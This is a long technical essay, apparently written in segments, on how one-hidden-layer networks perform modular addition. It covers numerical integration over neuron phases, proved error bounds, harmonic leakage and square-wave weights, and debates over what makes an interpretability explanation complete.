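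For 5 + 4 mod 7, the three squaring neurons from the earlier example become rectangles with a total area of π/2 (about 1.571) once the shared factor that depends on a − b is divided out. The integral for the correct answer is also π/2. A squaring network can therefore reach its infinite-width limit with three evenly spaced neurons per frequency. Using more than three only rescales the logits, except when there are exactly four.

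### Why a corner slows convergence

ReLU's integrand has infinitely many harmonics, so at every width some of them alias. The size of the error depends on how quickly the harmonics shrink. In *Notes on the convergence of trapezoidal-rule quadrature*, Johnson (2007) uses integration by parts to show that if a periodic function is continuous but its slope jumps, its mth harmonic shrinks like 1/m², and the error of the N-point trapezoidal rule shrinks like 1/N².

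Weideman (2002), in *Numerical Integration of Periodic Functions*, works this out for |sin(x/2)|, which has the same kind of corner as the absolute value of a cosine. Its integral from 0 to 2π is exactly 4, while the rule gives

(2π/N) · cot(π/(2N))

With 10 points this is 3.967, and with 20 points it is 3.992. Doubling the number of points divides the error by about four.

The curve h(φ) has corners where ReLU switches on and off. For an odd number n of evenly spaced neurons, with n at least 5, the largest relative error in the correct answer's logit is

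(3π/(4n)) · [cot(π/(2n)) − cot(3π/(2n))] − 1

which is close to π²/(4n²) for large n. With five neurons it is 11%, the same variation in height that appeared earlier when the harmonics were added directly. The corners move round the circle as a + b changes, so no finite arrangement of phases can suit every possible angle.

GELU has no corner. Trefethen and Weideman prove that for periodic functions that are smooth enough (analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point), the error shrinks at least geometrically. Each extra point then divides the error bound by roughly a fixed factor greater than 1. More precisely, suppose the function remains analytic, and no larger than M, when its angle has an imaginary part of size up to α. The error is then at most

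4πM/(e^(αN) − 1)

A GELU applied to a cosine remains analytic for every α. Increasing α makes the denominator grow faster but also increases M. Choosing the best α for each N gives convergence faster than any geometric rate. Trefethen and Weideman show the same effect with e^(cos θ), for which 12 points give an error of 6.5 × 10⁻¹².

The table gives the largest error in the correct answer's logit, relative to the integral, over all possible angles. For GELU, the pre-activations have height 2, the largest they can reach when the table waves have height 1.

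| Evenly spaced neurons | Squaring | GELU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.20% | 10.8% |
| 7 | 0 | 0.0016% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 0 | 0.000007% | 3.1% |

Using nine neurons instead of five reduces ReLU's error by a factor of three to four and GELU's by a factor of about 30,000. GELU loses much of this advantage when its input waves are very large, because its smooth bend then covers only a narrow range of phases. The sum behaves as if GELU had a corner until the neurons' phases are close enough together to resolve the bend.

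The exception found earlier, a ReLU network with p evenly spaced neurons per frequency, has logits that follow the pizza formula exactly, even though its sums do not equal the integral. For 5 + 4 mod 7, the seven rectangles have a total area of 0.649 instead of 0.667. The shortfall is 2.7% for every question, so it changes only the scale of the logits. Exact logits require only that the quadrature error have the same effect on every question.

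### Random and uneven phases

Networks with random phases also approximate an integral, but by Monte Carlo integration, which averages a function at randomly chosen points. The proof in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* divides each logit by the number of neurons, so each logit is a Monte Carlo average. Because a and b have separate tables with independent phases, the average approximates a double integral over both phases. As shown earlier, this average has no factor that depends on a − b, so the double integral gives clock logits, while the single integral gives pizza logits. The ReLU layer can therefore produce either formula, depending on whether the phases for a and b vary together or independently.

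Monte Carlo errors shrink only like 1/√N, even for squaring. Monte Carlo sampling doesn't rely on smoothness, so Swaroop's proof covers tables made of square waves as well as cosines. But a shared-table ReLU network with random phases needs about 100,000 neurons per frequency to bring the typical error in the correct answer's logit down to 1%, while 17 neurons with evenly spaced phases keep even the largest error below 1%.

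Trained phases are neither random nor evenly spaced, so neither error formula applies to them directly. Trefethen and Weideman tested how uneven spacing affects a numerical estimate of the integral of e^(cos θ). They moved three of the 12 points by 0.2 to 0.4 radians and recalculated the weights for the new positions. The error rose from 6.5 × 10⁻¹² to about 10⁻⁶, which is still small. Recalculating the weights matters because the ordinary trapezoidal rule's error on uneven points shrinks only with the square of the spacing.

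Uneven phases need not cause error in a squaring network, because only the waves with phases 2φ and 4φ have to cancel. To match its integral at every angle, a ReLU network would also have to cancel the waves with phases 6φ, 8φ and every higher even multiple, and the waves from its linear half with phases φ and 3φ. No finite set of neurons with positive strengths can cancel them all.

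## Can the integral account be proved without trying every input?

Because trained phases are irregular, a bound on the quadrature error has to come from the trained weights. Yip and colleagues computed a bound that holds for every a, b and c and takes only one pass over the neurons. The bound shows that the integral predicts the network's main waves better than a guess of zero. But the bound is 11 to 16 times larger than the error they measured, and it does not prove that the network's answers are correct.

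### Grading an explanation by its proof

The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). They turn an explanation of a network into a proof about its performance, then measure how tight the proved bound is and how much computation it takes to check the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the tightness of the bound as a measure of the explanation's accuracy, and the amount of computation as a measure of its simplicity.

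Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program takes a network's weights and returns a number, such as a lower bound on accuracy. The argument shows that this number is valid for any weights. For any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, the program uses the worst possible behavior. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

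Some proofs require no understanding of the network. Running it on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes the most computation, while running it on none proves only that accuracy is at least 0%. In *40* (Filan, 2025), a podcast interview, Gross points out that running half the inputs can prove 50% accuracy, so the provable bound can rise linearly with the number of inputs run. A proof based on an explanation has to give a tighter bound than this for the same computation. Only the time needed to check the proof counts, not the time spent finding it.

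Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks have attention but no ReLU layer. They attend about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the integer just below it, and copy whatever they attend to. The table gives averages over all 151 networks.

| Proof | Accuracy proved | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
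| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also use the fact that attention depends mostly on a number's size | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The middle proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation needed to try every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It works because, in these networks, correct answers on certain simple inputs guarantee correct answers on mixtures of them.

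The guarantees from the proofs that take the least computation depend heavily on technique. The proof behind the 70.2% figure uses a trick for adding two uncertain quantities, which separates out an average before assuming the worst about what remains. Without the trick, a proof that takes about as much computation guarantees only 34.9% for the same networks and explanation.

Worst-case errors also compound. *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides from a talk on this work, gives the example of a product of four matrices. The largest difference between two entries in the same row of the product is about 1.8, but the method that takes the least compute only proves that it is below about 97. That method assumes that the errors from the separate matrices always reinforce each other.

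### Bounding the error of each rectangle

Trying every input to the modular addition network means running 3,481 pairs through a layer with 131,072 weights, which takes about 456 million multiplications. A computer does this almost instantly, so the purpose of a shorter proof is to test the explanation. Yip and colleagues wanted a proof whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of weights. Once the neurons' phases and strengths are available, computing their error bound takes a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons plus the modulus, or 512 + 59.

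They bound only the half of ReLU that does the useful work, |x|/2, and propose storing the linear half's contribution in a table. With |x| in place of ReLU, the curve that the rectangles follow is

h(φ) = |cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)| · cos(ωc + 2φ)

and its integral is (4/3)cos(ω(a + b − c)), twice the value for ReLU.

The bound depends on how fast this curve can change. Call the two angles in the formula x and y. As φ increases, x changes at rate 1 and y at rate 2, so the slope of h is never larger than

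|sin x| · |cos y| + 2|cos x| · |sin y|

For a given x, the largest possible value of this expression is √(sin²x + 4cos²x), which is at most 2. The curve's height at φ therefore differs from its height at a neuron's phase φᵢ by at most 2|φ − φᵢ|.

Now take a rectangle of width w whose centre is a distance d from its neuron's phase. Adding up the largest possible height difference across the rectangle limits the error in its area to

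- w²/2 + 2d² if the phase lies inside the rectangle
- 2wd if it lies outside

At frequency 12, the rectangles have an average width of 0.054 radians. A rectangle of that width has an error of at most 0.0015 if it is centred on its neuron's phase, and at most 0.0058 if its centre is one full width away. Because the rectangles are laid end to end, their centres shift away from their neurons' phases wherever the neurons' strengths don't match the gaps between phases.

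The formula printed in the paper swaps the inside and outside cases, so it would give a centred rectangle zero error. If the code has the same mistake, the published bounds need to be recalculated. The corrected bounds could be higher or lower, depending on the phases.

The sum of these limits is the bound on the quadrature error. It contains no a, b or c, so one number covers every question. Yip and colleagues then add a term for neurons whose output phase ψᵢ is not exactly twice the input phase. Changing the angle of a cosine by some amount changes its value by at most that amount, so the extra error is at most

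Σᵢ wᵢ · |ψᵢ − 2φᵢ|

At frequency 12 this comes to 0.14. The widths add up to 2π, so the average mismatch is about 0.022 radians, or 1.3°.

Yip and colleagues tighten the error bound in two ways. Because the curve is periodic, they can rotate the row of rectangles to wherever the bound is smallest. The curve also repeats after half a turn, so they can fold the circle in half, which places neurons from opposite sides next to each other and makes every rectangle half as wide. They then bound the error on the half circle and double that bound.

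### Measured errors and proved bounds

The relative error is the error divided by 0.85, the average size of the integral over all questions. A bound on the relative error is vacuous unless it is below 1, because guessing that the integral is always zero would be wrong by 0.85 on average.

| | Frequency 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
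| Bound on the whole circle, with phase mismatch | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Bound on the folded circle, with phase mismatch | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Published relative bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The published relative bounds match the folded-circle totals divided by 0.85, up to rounding. Without the folding, the bounds would be about 0.86, 0.69, 0.66 and 0.59, which are looser but still not vacuous. The measured errors vary slightly between the paper's tables, and an appendix that separates the sine and cosine parts lists values from 0.02 to 0.06.

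Yip and colleagues say the bounds are far from the actual errors "because we don't completely understand numerical integration." They would like to centre each rectangle on its neuron and account for the places where rectangles overlap or leave gaps. The errors from an overlap and a neighbouring gap partly cancel, but they found no efficient way to calculate this cancellation, and their attempts to bound it were too crude.

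A slope bound would be loose even for an ideal network. With 116 equal rectangles, each centred on its neuron's phase, the whole-circle formula gives a bound of 0.17, or 20% of the average integral. The actual error of such an evenly spaced sum is about 0.1%. Nearly all of the difference arises because the formula adds the sizes of errors that have opposite signs, instead of letting them cancel.

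The bound is weaker for the whole ReLU. ReLU's integral is half as large, so the baseline falls to 0.42, but the slope can still reach 2. At frequency 12, the folded-circle bound is 0.55, which exceeds the baseline and is therefore vacuous by Yip and colleagues' test. At the other three frequencies, the bounds are 0.37, 0.40 and 0.34, roughly 80% to 95% of the baseline. The clearly non-vacuous results in the main text thus depend on treating the linear half separately.

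However, this test compares a worst-case bound with an average. The zero guess is off by 0.42 on average but by 0.67 at worst. Compared with 0.67, a bound of 0.55 would be a modest improvement.

None of these bounds proves that the network adds correctly. Suppose the four frequencies contribute equally, with waves of height 1. When a = b, the correct answer scores 4 and the highest wrong answer scores 1.89, so the correct answer still scores highest if every logit is off by less than 1.06. On the same scale, the four proved bounds allow a total error of about 1.4, while the measured errors add up to about 0.1.

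The bounds also leave out parts of the network. Yip and colleagues say a complete proof would have to cover, among other things, the linear half, the biases and the connections that bypass the ReLU layer. It would also have to confirm, with equally little computation, that the weights follow the stated waves. They call this step relatively straightforward but have not carried it out.

### Does the result hold for other networks?

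Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks that differed only in their starting weights and training pairs. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input table and its output weights, apart from neurons whose largest component was a constant. In 78 of these 100, the output phases followed the doubled input phases with R² above 0.9 at every main frequency. The spacing between phases was less consistent. The standard deviation of the gaps was smaller than their mean in only 54 of the 100, so in the other 46 the phases were no more regular than random ones by that measure.

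Of the 358 main frequencies across the 100 networks, 295 (82%) had all measured relative errors below 0.1. Among these, the median bound was 0.40, or 47% of the 0.85 baseline, and 99% of the bounds were below the baseline. Yip and colleagues conclude that their method gives a non-vacuous bound whenever numerical integration occurs. But they identified those cases by measuring the error on every input, so the median covers only frequencies already known to fit well.

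Yip and colleagues report no bounds for the other 51 networks. In 27 of these, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons had mismatched frequencies, so the integral may still describe almost the whole layer, with the mismatched neurons adding a small error. The remaining 24 had more. They chose a training time long enough for networks to get every pair right, which suggests that a network can add correctly even if some of its neurons don't fit the account. The replication supports numerical integration as a common mechanism in this architecture, but about a third of the networks remain untested.

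### A tighter bound from harmonics

The harmonics that explained the error of evenly spaced neurons could also give a tighter bound for uneven ones. Replacing |cos| with its Fourier series splits the quadrature error into terms, and the size of each term depends on a sum over the neurons:

S(j) = the length of the arrow Σᵢ wᵢ · (cos jφᵢ, sin jφᵢ), for j = 2, 4, 6, ...

Computing each S(j) takes one pass over the neurons and does not depend on a, b or c. Unlike a sum of slope limits, S(j) allows opposing contributions from different neurons to cancel. The coefficients on these sums shrink like 1/j², so all the sums after the first 51 together contribute at most 0.04, or about 5% of the baseline. With about 116 neurons per frequency, the first 51 sums contain roughly 6,000 terms for each frequency.

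Using each neuron's actual output phase would remove the separate mismatch term but require about twice as many sums. Two more sums would bound the linear half. Yip and colleagues do not use this approach, and how tight the bound would be depends on the trained weights. S(2) and S(4) have the largest coefficients, and the small measured errors suggest that both are small.

Gross describes another simplification in his interview with Filan. As shown earlier, the integral for any activation is cos(ω(a + b − c)) times a number that doesn't depend on c. A proof that the correct answer ranks first therefore only has to show that this number is positive, without computing its exact value. For a trained network, the proof would still need an error bound, because considering a different answer shifts every phase, and a sum over unevenly spaced phases changes slightly when they shift.

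The condition for this in an appendix by Yip and colleagues is too weak. It requires only that the function integrated against cos 2θ is never negative. The function |sin θ| meets that requirement, but its integral against cos 2θ is −4/3, which would put the correct answer last.

### Proofs for other networks

No one appears to have published a tighter bound for this modular addition network, but later work has extended the method. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved accuracy bounds for networks with one hidden ReLU layer. The networks' task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Each input has 120 possible values, which gives 14,400 pairs.

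The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and finds how far the correct answer's logit is above the others. It then bounds how much the trained network's logits can differ from the ideal ones, and counts an input as correct if the correct answer's lead is larger than this bound. The idealised network is so symmetric that running it on one input gives the lead for all of them.

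The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 trained networks, but about half received a bound near 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks did not fit the explanation. Some lacked neurons that the explanation requires. They speculate that these networks approximate the required sum by numerical integration, as in Yip and colleagues' account.

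They also warn against reading too much into a vacuous bound. An earlier explanation of the same networks gave only vacuous bounds, even though its observations about individual neurons were correct. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and some of the worst-case assumptions may be stricter than necessary. The same caution applies to the 0.55 for whole ReLU at frequency 12, since the measured error there is only about 5% of what the proof allows.

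Writing each proof by hand limits the method to small networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct proofs from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes a model's activations at many layers with one shared set of features. For each ReLU neuron, the proof keeps the feature with the strongest effect and counts the rest as error. In a small language model trained on children's stories, this gave non-vacuous bounds within single ReLU layers but not for the whole model. Each layer can amplify the errors from the layer before it, much as in the four-matrix example.

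Other researchers replace worst-case proofs with estimates of how errors typically combine. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* shares a draft by Gabriel Wu that explains Gross and colleagues' maximum-finding network this way. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that such estimates can take less compute than running sample inputs, though its result is for wide networks with random, untrained weights.

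If the phases in the modular addition network were random, its error would be much larger. Training must have coordinated the neurons' phases and strengths so that their errors cancel, and a tight proof would have to account for that coordination.

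## What do trained ReLU networks do that the integral leaves out?

The integral predicts pizza logits, which shrink towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. In the trained network that Yip and colleagues studied, the logits shrink much less. The pizza formula explains 86% of the variance in these logits, while the clock formula, which has no factor depending on a − b, explains 98%.

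Quadrature error was only 3% to 5%, too small to explain the misfit. ReLU is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2, and the integral describes the |x|/2 half well. For the part of the logits that comes from that half, the pizza formula has an R² of 0.99 and the clock formula 0.85. (Perfect pizza logits would give the clock formula 8/π², or about 0.81.) The misfit comes from the x/2 half, which integrates to zero if every table is a single cosine.

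### A second wave at twice the frequency

The tables are not quite single cosines. Most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. Neurons with main frequency 12 have a second wave at 24, and those with main frequency 22 have one at 15, because 44 and 15 add up to 59 and so give the same cosine. If the main wave has phase φ, the second has a phase of about 2φ + π. With β for the height of the second wave relative to the main one, a neuron's entry for the number j is proportional to

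cos(ωj + φ) + β cos(2ωj + 2φ + π)

The network averages the entries for a and b. Writing θ = ω(a + b)/2 + φ as before, the pre-activation is

cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos θ − β cos(ω(a − b)) · cos 2θ

When a and b are nearly opposite, cos(ω(a − b)/2) is close to zero, so the main wave almost disappears. But cos(ω(a − b)) is close to −1, so the second wave is at full height. The second wave also already has the form cos 2θ, which the output weights pick out.

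To find what the second wave adds to the logits, Yip and colleagues pass it through a ReLU of its own and integrate over all phases. For a second wave of height 1,

∫ ReLU(−cos(ω(a − b)) cos 2θ) · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = −(π/2) · cos(ω(a − b)) · cos(ω(a + b − c))

The sine part of the output wave again integrates to zero, which leaves cos(ω(a + b − c)) times

∫ ReLU(q cos 2θ) · cos 2θ dθ, where q = −cos(ω(a − b))

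Over a full circle, cos² 2θ integrates to π. ReLU keeps only the angles where q cos 2θ is positive, and these account for half of that total whether q is positive or negative, so the integral is qπ/2.

When a and b are nearly opposite, the result is close to +(π/2) · cos(ω(a + b − c)), which raises the correct answer's logit most. When a = b, the result has the opposite sign and lowers the correct answer's logit. The second wave therefore makes the logits depend less on a − b.

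### Why the two contributions can be added

The calculation applies ReLU to each wave separately and adds the results, but each neuron in a trained network applies ReLU once, to the sum of both waves. The two results are not generally equal. For example, ReLU(1 − 1) is 0, but ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1. In an appendix, Yip and colleagues put both waves inside one ReLU and show that the logits still follow a cosine in a + b − c, but they leave its height as an unevaluated integral.

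The linear half closes most of the gap. Halving a sum is the same as halving each part and adding, so the two waves contribute separately to x/2. The main wave contributes nothing there, as before. The second wave contributes

½ · (−β cos(ω(a − b))) · π = −(π/2) · β cos(ω(a − b))

which is the whole of the second integral. On its own, the second wave contributes nothing through |x|/2, since a quarter turn of θ reverses the sign of cos 2θ but leaves |cos 2θ| unchanged.

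This reconciles two explanations in the same paper. The main text attributes the clock-like logits to the second wave, while another appendix attributes them to the linear half of ReLU. Both are right, because the second wave affects the logits mainly through the linear half. (That appendix also contains a sign error. It describes one part of the linear contribution as never negative, but the coefficient is negative, so that part lowers the correct answer's score when a and b are close.)

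The remaining error is in |x|/2, where the second wave slightly changes the effect of the main one. The table gives the height of the logit wave, calculated directly with β = 1/6, relative to its maximum without the second wave.

| Angle between a and b | Main wave only | Both waves, \|x\|/2 half | Both waves, linear half | Both waves, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.39 | 0.57 |
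| 90° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 150° | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Treating the two waves as if each had its own ReLU overestimates the height by at most about 0.13. With both waves, the height stays between 0.39 and 0.71, whereas with only one it can fall to zero. Adding the second wave raises the height from 0.22 to 0.47 for 1 + 4 mod 7 and lowers it from 0.90 to 0.64 for 5 + 4 mod 7.

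Setting β = 1/6 gives an R² of about 0.87 for the pizza formula and 0.97 for the clock formula, close to the measured 0.86 and 0.98. A second wave of this height accounts for under 3% of the variance in the pre-activations, consistent with the finding that the main wave explains more than 96% in most neurons. The second wave has a large effect for its size because the output weights match it directly. Per unit of height, it adds π/2 to the logits, compared with ⅔ for the main wave.

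The linear half can only add a function of a to a function of b, but the correction has exactly this form:

2cos(ω(a − b)) · cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(2a − c)) + cos(ω(2b − c))

These waves produced the false peaks at 2a and 2b. Here they have a negative sign, and with β = 1/6 they cancel about nine tenths of the matching waves from the |x|/2 half.

This effect remains in the integral over infinitely many neurons, so widening the network would not remove it. It is also common in the networks Yip and colleagues trained from other starting weights, where about 84% of neurons had their second-largest wave at twice the main frequency, and the phase rule usually held with an R² above 0.9. The pizza formula is therefore the wrong infinite-width limit for this architecture's full logits. The effect depends on a and b sharing a table. If they have separate tables with independent phases, the average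 logits have no a − b factor to correct, and the second wave's linear contribution averages to zero.

### Leakage into other harmonics

Training also adds waves at new frequencies to ReLU neurons. He et al. trained 512 ReLU neurons with shared tables for p = 23, starting each neuron with small weights at a single frequency. After 30,000 steps, a neuron that began at frequency 1 also had small waves at frequencies 3 and 5 in its input table, and at 2 and 3 in its output weights. Squaring neurons in a similar experiment stayed at their original frequency.

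The paper is inconsistent about which multiples of the main frequency can appear. Its proposition restricts the output weights to odd multiples, but the equations in the proof apply that restriction to the input table instead. The proof's last line also has "even" where those equations have "odd". The equations agree with the experiment, and a direct calculation confirms them.

Early in training, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability. As a result, the gradient that updates a neuron's output weight for c is proportional to the neuron's average output over all pairs that add to c, minus its average over all pairs. This difference follows the curve |cos(ωc/2 + φ)|, which contains waves at every multiple of the main frequency. Their relative sizes match those of the even harmonics of a clipped cosine, so the waves at two and three times the main frequency are 20% and 8.6%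 as large as the main one.

This leakage is useful because an output wave at r times the main frequency uses harmonic 2r of the clipped cosine, which would otherwise go unused or have to cancel across evenly spaced neurons. The signs match for every r, so each extra output wave adds a logit wave that peaks at the correct answer. If the output weights followed the gradient's proportions, the added wave at twice the frequency would be 4% as high as the main one.

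For an input entry, the gradient adds up the output weights over all partners b for which the neuron is active. With y for the entry's angle within its wave, the result is proportional to

|sin y| · cos y

The gradient is zero at the peak of the wave, where y = 0, because the neuron is active there for every b and its output weights add up to zero. It is strongest 45° to either side, so training raises the shoulders of the wave and flattens its top. The gradient curve contains only odd multiples of the main frequency. The component at three times the main frequency is 60% as large as the one at the main frequency, and the component at five times is 14% as large. These figures describe the initial rate of growth, not the final weights.

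The second wave in Yip and colleagues' network is at an even multiple, so the early gradient cannot explain it. That wave probably grows later, once the network has begun to separate the answers and the weak logits for nearly opposite pairs account for more of the loss.

It is less clear whether the odd multiples persist in a regularised network. He and colleagues also trained a network on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. After the network memorised its training pairs, each neuron had one strong frequency and several weaker ones, and weight decay then removed most of the weaker ones. This suggests regularisation leaves cleaner cosines, but a study with a different architecture found the opposite.

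### Square waves instead of cosines

Swaroop trained ReLU networks on 30% of the pairs for p = 97, also with strong weight decay. The networks had 256 neurons and separate tables for a and b. With all 15 random seeds, the input tables came out close to square waves. Nearly all entries were near one of two values, one positive and one negative, with intermediate values only where the wave changed sign. In each neuron with a clear frequency, the three tables still shared that frequency, and their phases satisfied φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂ almost exactly.

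A square wave is a sum of odd harmonics:

(4/π) · [cos x − (1/3)cos 3x + (1/5)cos 5x − ...]

The trained tables were rounder than a perfect square wave, whose third and fifth harmonics are 33% and 20% of the main wave. As Swaroop widened the networks to as many as 512 neurons, the third harmonic rose to 22% and the fifth to 7%, while other frequencies stayed at about 4% to 6%. Square waves appeared at every width from 96 neurons up and for all seven other moduli tested, so this departure from cosines becomes stronger in wide, regularised networks.

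If a neuron's tables are perfect square waves with entries 1 and −1, rather than cosines, its pre-activation can only be 2, 0 or −2, which ReLU turns into 2, 0 and 0. The neuron is therefore active only when a and b both lie in its positive half of the circle. Only the activation function's values at those three points matter, so the corner that makes ReLU's integral converge slowly no longer has a special role.

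The average over random phases is still a clock logit, (2/π²) · cos(ω(a + b − c)), about 50% larger than with cosine tables. The noise is also larger, so the mean-to-deviation ratio for the correct answer rises only from 0.281 to 0.299. By that measure, cosine tables need about 14% more neurons to match square tables. Square inputs with cosine output weights raised the accuracy of the random-phase networks with 128 neurons from 74.8% to 79.7%, but cosines did better with squaring neurons.

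Swaroop also tested whether the shape matters in trained networks. For each neuron, he kept only the main frequency and the three phases, and replaced the weights with ideal waves of height 1. Both idealised versions use cosine output weights. The table gives accuracy on unseen pairs.

| Trained network | Original weights | Cosine inputs | Square inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, correct labels | 99.98% | 99.96% | 99.92% |
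| Just after memorising, correct labels | 0.00% | 81.0% | 85.2% |
| Fully trained, 30% wrong labels | 0.40% | 94.3% | 95.8% |

In a fully trained network with correct labels, cosines work as well as square waves. The frequencies and phases are enough to give the right answers, so a cosine model can describe how the network adds even if it gets the weights and exact logits wrong. The other two rows show that networks can have useful frequencies and phases and still fail on nearly every unseen pair.

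Swaroop suggests that ReLU networks learn square waves because square waves are slightly more accurate. The gradient may be another reason. Suppose b's table is already a square wave with values L and −L. If an entry for a lies between −L and L, the neuron is active for exactly half of the possible b, and the gradient pushes the entry outwards. Once the entry exceeds L, the neuron is active for every b, the output weights cancel, and only weight decay acts on the entry, pulling it back. Entries would therefore collect near L and −L. The outward push is weak near a sign change, which would leave intermediate values there, as in the trained tables. This argument uses the gradient from early in training, so it is only suggestive for later training.

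It would also explain why square waves appeared only with ReLU. Swaroop repeated the training with GELU and SiLU (both smooth relatives of ReLU), squaring, and tanh (an S-shaped odd function). None produced square waves, but all except tanh followed the usual phase condition. The slopes of GELU and squaring keep changing as their input grows, so the gradient does not cancel the same way once an entry passes L.

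The tanh networks still reached 99.6% accuracy, with output phases equal to φ₁ + φ₂ in some neurons and half a turn away in others. Biases are a likely reason for this difference. A bias shifts tanh off centre and gives it an even part, whose second harmonic has the opposite sign to the bias. Neurons with positive biases would then need the extra half turn.

### A neuron that never settles on one frequency

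In all the departures so far, each neuron still has one main frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proves that ReLU training does not guarantee this. If a single neuron with separate tables is trained without weight decay on every pair for a prime p of at least 5, there is a positive probability that its weights end up spread equally over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

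In the simplest case, the neuron starts active for only one pair, 0 + 0, and its output weight for the correct answer, 0, is lower than for all the others. The neuron therefore makes the correct answer less likely, and training lowers its pre-activation to zero. From then on the neuron outputs zero for every pair, so it receives no gradient and its weights stop changing. Each table has one value at 0 and another everywhere else. Its variation is split equally among all the frequencies, so each of the three frequencies accounts for a third of it when p = 7, and each of the 56 accounts for about 1.8% when p = 113.

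An appendix, which Memana adapted from a draft by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, proves that a neuron can also stay active forever without specialising in one frequency. This neuron starts out active on only one pair, with a high output weight for that pair's correct answer. Training keeps increasing its confidence on that pair, while its output for all other pairs stays at zero. It memorises one sum, and its weights again approach an equal mixture of all frequencies.

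We can infer little about wide networks from these cases. One neuron cannot solve the task, and both constructions require a starting point where exactly one of the p² pairs activates the neuron. If the initial table entries are independent draws from the same bell-shaped distribution centred at zero, the probability of this is at most p²/2^p, or about 10⁻³⁰ for p = 113. Neurons can also become inactive from other starting points, but an inactive neuron adds nothing to the logits, and weight decay would shrink its weights towards zero.

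The proof depends on ReLU being exactly zero for negative inputs, so it extends to smooth activations with the same property but not to GELU. It covers ordinary gradient descent on all pairs, but not optimisers such as Adam. It does not contradict He and colleagues' proof that one frequency comes to dominate each neuron, because that proof assumes a squaring activation and small initial weights.

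Wide trained networks contain some neurons without a clear frequency. In Swaroop's ReLU networks, these were roughly 23 of the 256 neurons, and setting their outputs to zero changed accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points on average.

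## Does an approximate account count as a full mechanistic explanation?

The wave account describes trained ReLU networks closely but leaves something out. Researchers disagree about how much an explanation can omit and still be complete. In 2023, Gromov claimed "complete interpretability" for what networks with a squaring activation learn. In 2024, Yip and colleagues objected that the ReLU layer in modular addition networks was still a black box. In 2026, He and colleagues announced a "full mechanistic interpretation" of ReLU networks they had trained, but they derived its central formula for the squaring activation.

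### What "full" could mean

Gromov's standard for a full explanation is a formula for the weights. He wrote down weights that solve the task, showed that training finds similar ones, and concluded that the network learns to add waves whose sum peaks at the correct answer. His networks also learned to multiply modulo p, but he found no formula for those weights, so by this standard their method remained unexplained.

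He et al. want to explain how the separate neurons in a trained network combine into one answer, and how training produces those neurons from random starting weights.

Yip and colleagues require an explanation to be shorter than the thing it explains. Linear layers of width m combine into a single matrix, so m² numbers describe any number of them. ReLUs between the layers prevent this, and describing k layers then takes about km² numbers. Running a ReLU layer on every input doesn't help, because a list of all its outputs is no shorter than the behavior itself. Yip and colleagues criticize Zhong and colleagues for using this method to confirm that the ReLU layer doubles angles. They also want short explanations because unusual behavior could hide in whatever an explanation leaves undetermined, which matters to anyone who wants to detect anomalies or guarantee how a network acts in the worst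 case.

The strictest standard would require a description to account for everything in the weights. A printout of the weights would meet that standard without explaining anything, so completeness is only interesting if the description is also short. But making a description more complete tends to make it longer. The table shows this tradeoff for the 512-neuron network with p = 59 that Yip and colleagues studied, treated as a shared-table network.

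| Description of the ReLU layer | Numbers needed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Every input table and output weight | 60,416 | Biases, and connections that bypass the layer |
| One wave per neuron (frequency, two phases, strength) | 2,048 | Also each neuron's weaker waves |
| One integral per frequency (frequency, height) | 8 | Also the uneven spacing and strengths of the neurons |

Some of what the shorter descriptions leave out also follows a pattern. Besides the second wave at twice the main frequency, Yip and colleagues found a pattern in the third-largest wave of neurons with main frequency 12. When that wave was at frequency 36, three times the main frequency, its phase was about 3φ + π. This phase flattens the top of the main wave, as in Swaroop's square waves. They found no pattern in the fourth-largest waves. In most of their networks, the connections that bypass the layer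 accounted for less than 3% of the variance in the logits.

By the strictest standard, the account of this network is unfinished. The fourth-largest waves may be noise left over from training, or they may do something that nobody has worked out.

### An exact formula and a trained network

The exact formulas for squaring networks describe hand-built networks. Trained squaring networks match these formulas only roughly, so the explanation of them is approximate, as it is for ReLU networks.

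Gromov measured the mismatch with the inverse participation ratio, which is high when a table's strength is concentrated at one frequency and low when it is spread over many. The ratio rose sharply as his network began to generalise but levelled off below the value for his formula. He says that "quite a bit of noise" remains in the final solution, and that more training and more data reduce it.

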